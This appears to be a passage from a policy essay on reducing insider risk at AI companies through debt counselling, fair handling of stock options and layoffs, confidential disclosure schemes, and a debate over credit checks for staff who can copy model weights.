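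A debt counsellor can negotiate with creditors and draw up a budget. People who seek counselling tend to end up with better credit records, though the counselling may not be the reason. An AI company's counselling service would need advisers who understand debts in other countries, since many technical staff come from abroad. It should also cover contractors, who are less likely to have shares or savings.

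Some employees get into debt because of the way their company pays them. Staff who leave a private company often have only 90 days to exercise their stock options. Someone with options to buy 100,000 shares at $5 each would need $500,000. If the shares are worth $25 each, the tax on paper gains described earlier could more than double that cost. The company could give leavers several years to decide, although options exercised more than three months after leaving usually lose a tax advantage. It could also pay for independent tax advice before anyone buys.

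Employees who receive shares directly can owe more tax than their employer withholds. US employers commonly withhold 22% for federal income tax on the first $1 million of such pay in a year, but the top tax rate is 37%. An engineer already in the top bracket who received $1 million of shares could owe another $150,000, perhaps after the share price had fallen. The company should warn staff about the gap and let them sell enough shares to cover it.

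**Layoffs and departures.** When a company lays someone off, it should end their weight access by the time it tells them, but continue paying them for a few months. This matters especially to employees on H-1B visas, because their 60 days to find another job usually start after the last day for which they receive wages. If the company restricts where a weight custodian can work next, as the SL5 draft envisages, it should pay them for that period, though California law makes most restrictions on competing work unenforceable.

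Departing staff also need to know how fake consultancies operate and whom to call if one contacts them. This support should remain available for years after they leave. In Taiwan, for example, a former sergeant surnamed Chen met a Chinese operative ten years after leaving the army.

Nevo recommends clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies about threats or suspicious activity. The hardest person to reach is someone like Korbein Schultz, who had already taken money when he signed a promise to report suspicious contacts. A company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports a recruitment attempt before giving away confidential material, even if they have accepted payment for a harmless paper. It cannot promise that prosecutors will be as lenient, so it should also offer to pay for an independent lawyer.

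*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, argues that when employees report worrying behaviour by a colleague, the colleague should usually get help. Otherwise people may feel they are informing on a friend and say nothing. Rewards might encourage reports about recruiters. The Taiwanese researcher Su Tzu-yun wants the government to publicise rewards of NT$5 million to NT$10 million for helping to catch spies, at least 33 times what the reserve captain allegedly received. A company could test its reporting channel by sending staff realistic fake offers and counting the reports, without recording who didn't report them.

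### A worked example: an engineer reports a debt

Suppose an engineer maintains the storage for model weights and is one of the 20 people who can copy them with a second person's approval. She guaranteed her brother's business loan in another country. The business has failed, and the bank is demanding $240,000 from her. She has missed the first payments, but the debt doesn't appear on any US credit report. The table describes how a company with a good disclosure scheme might respond.

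| Time | What happens | Who learns of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | She calls the outside counselling service, which explains its confidentiality rules | Her counsellor |
| Day 3 | She agrees to speak to the company's personnel security officer | The officer |
| Day 5 | The officer and an employment lawyer decide whether to change her access | The lawyer |
| Week 3 | The counsellor negotiates a repayment plan, and the hardship scheme pays $20,000 of arrears to the bank | The scheme's lender |
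| Month 6 | The officer confirms that she is keeping to the plan and closes the case | Nobody new |

When someone discloses a debt, the security officer needs to know who the lender is, how the employee plans to repay the money, and whether anybody has asked about her work. Her manager doesn't need to know about the debt. The officer doesn't order a special search of her computer activity, because if every disclosure led to a search, colleagues would soon hear about it and stop disclosing.

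In this case her access stays the same. The lender is a genuine bank, nobody has tried to exploit the debt, and she already needs a colleague's approval to make a copy. She came forward herself and is repaying the money, both of which would count in her favour under the government's rules too.

If the officer and lawyer had decided to restrict her access, they would have given her written reasons and kept her pay and job title the same. She could then appeal within 15 days to a senior person outside the security team who had not been involved. Unlike the Appeal Board that hears contractors' clearance cases, this person would accept new evidence. The company would also review the restriction every 30 days so that it didn't become a permanent demotion.

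The counselling service keeps the employee's bank letters and deletes them a year after her case closes. The company's file contains only the dates, the decision and the reasons for it. California generally requires employers to keep personnel records for four years, so the company deletes the file after that, unless a legal dispute requires keeping it longer. Because the file holds so little, a hacker who broke into the company's records would learn almost nothing about her finances.

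The response would be different if a private lender had made the loan and offered to cancel a payment in return for details of how the company stores its models. The officer would suspend her ability to make copies that day and would contact the FBI. The counselling service should have warned her in the first call that it would have to report such an offer. She would keep her pay, and the hardship scheme could help her replace the loan so that she no longer owed the lender money. She could regain her access once investigators were satisfied that the lender could no longer pressure her and that she had not passed on anything confidential.

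### The case for and against stricter screening

Supporters of stricter screening can argue that a stolen model can't be recalled, so even a weak warning sign is worth checking. Voluntary schemes depend on staff disclosing their financial problems honestly, while a credit check also covers those who say nothing. Governments and nuclear plants already check people whose access could do great harm, and staff with access to the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks may warrant similar checks.

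One objection to credit checks is that nearly everyone they flag would be honest, and that they would miss about half of future insiders even on favourable assumptions. Removing unnecessary access can achieve as much without examining anyone's debts. But this objection is weaker once a company has already reduced access as far as it can. If 20 people must be able to copy weights, a check that flags 10% of honest staff would flag about two. Two careful conversations are much easier to manage than the 50 needed if the company checked 500 people.

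Opponents argue that stricter screening could make a company less secure by leading staff to hide their debts. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* warns that extreme monitoring damages privacy, trust and wellbeing. Mitch and colleagues add that requiring clearances could shut out foreign researchers and slow AI development.

Supporters of financial checks can reply that the US government combines them with a duty to report problems, and that adjudicators give people credit for coming forward. This shows that checks and self-reporting can coexist, but it doesn't show how many people hide their debts because of the checks. Dropping the checks might also lead managers to rely more on their own impressions, which seems to have hurt Black job-seekers in states that banned credit checks.

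Employees may be more willing to disclose debts if they can see what happened to others who did. A company could publish how many people reported money trouble over the past three years, how many lost access and how many got it back. If 30 people came forward and 28 kept their access throughout, those figures would reassure staff more than a promise of fair treatment. If most lost access, staff would have good reason to hide their debts.
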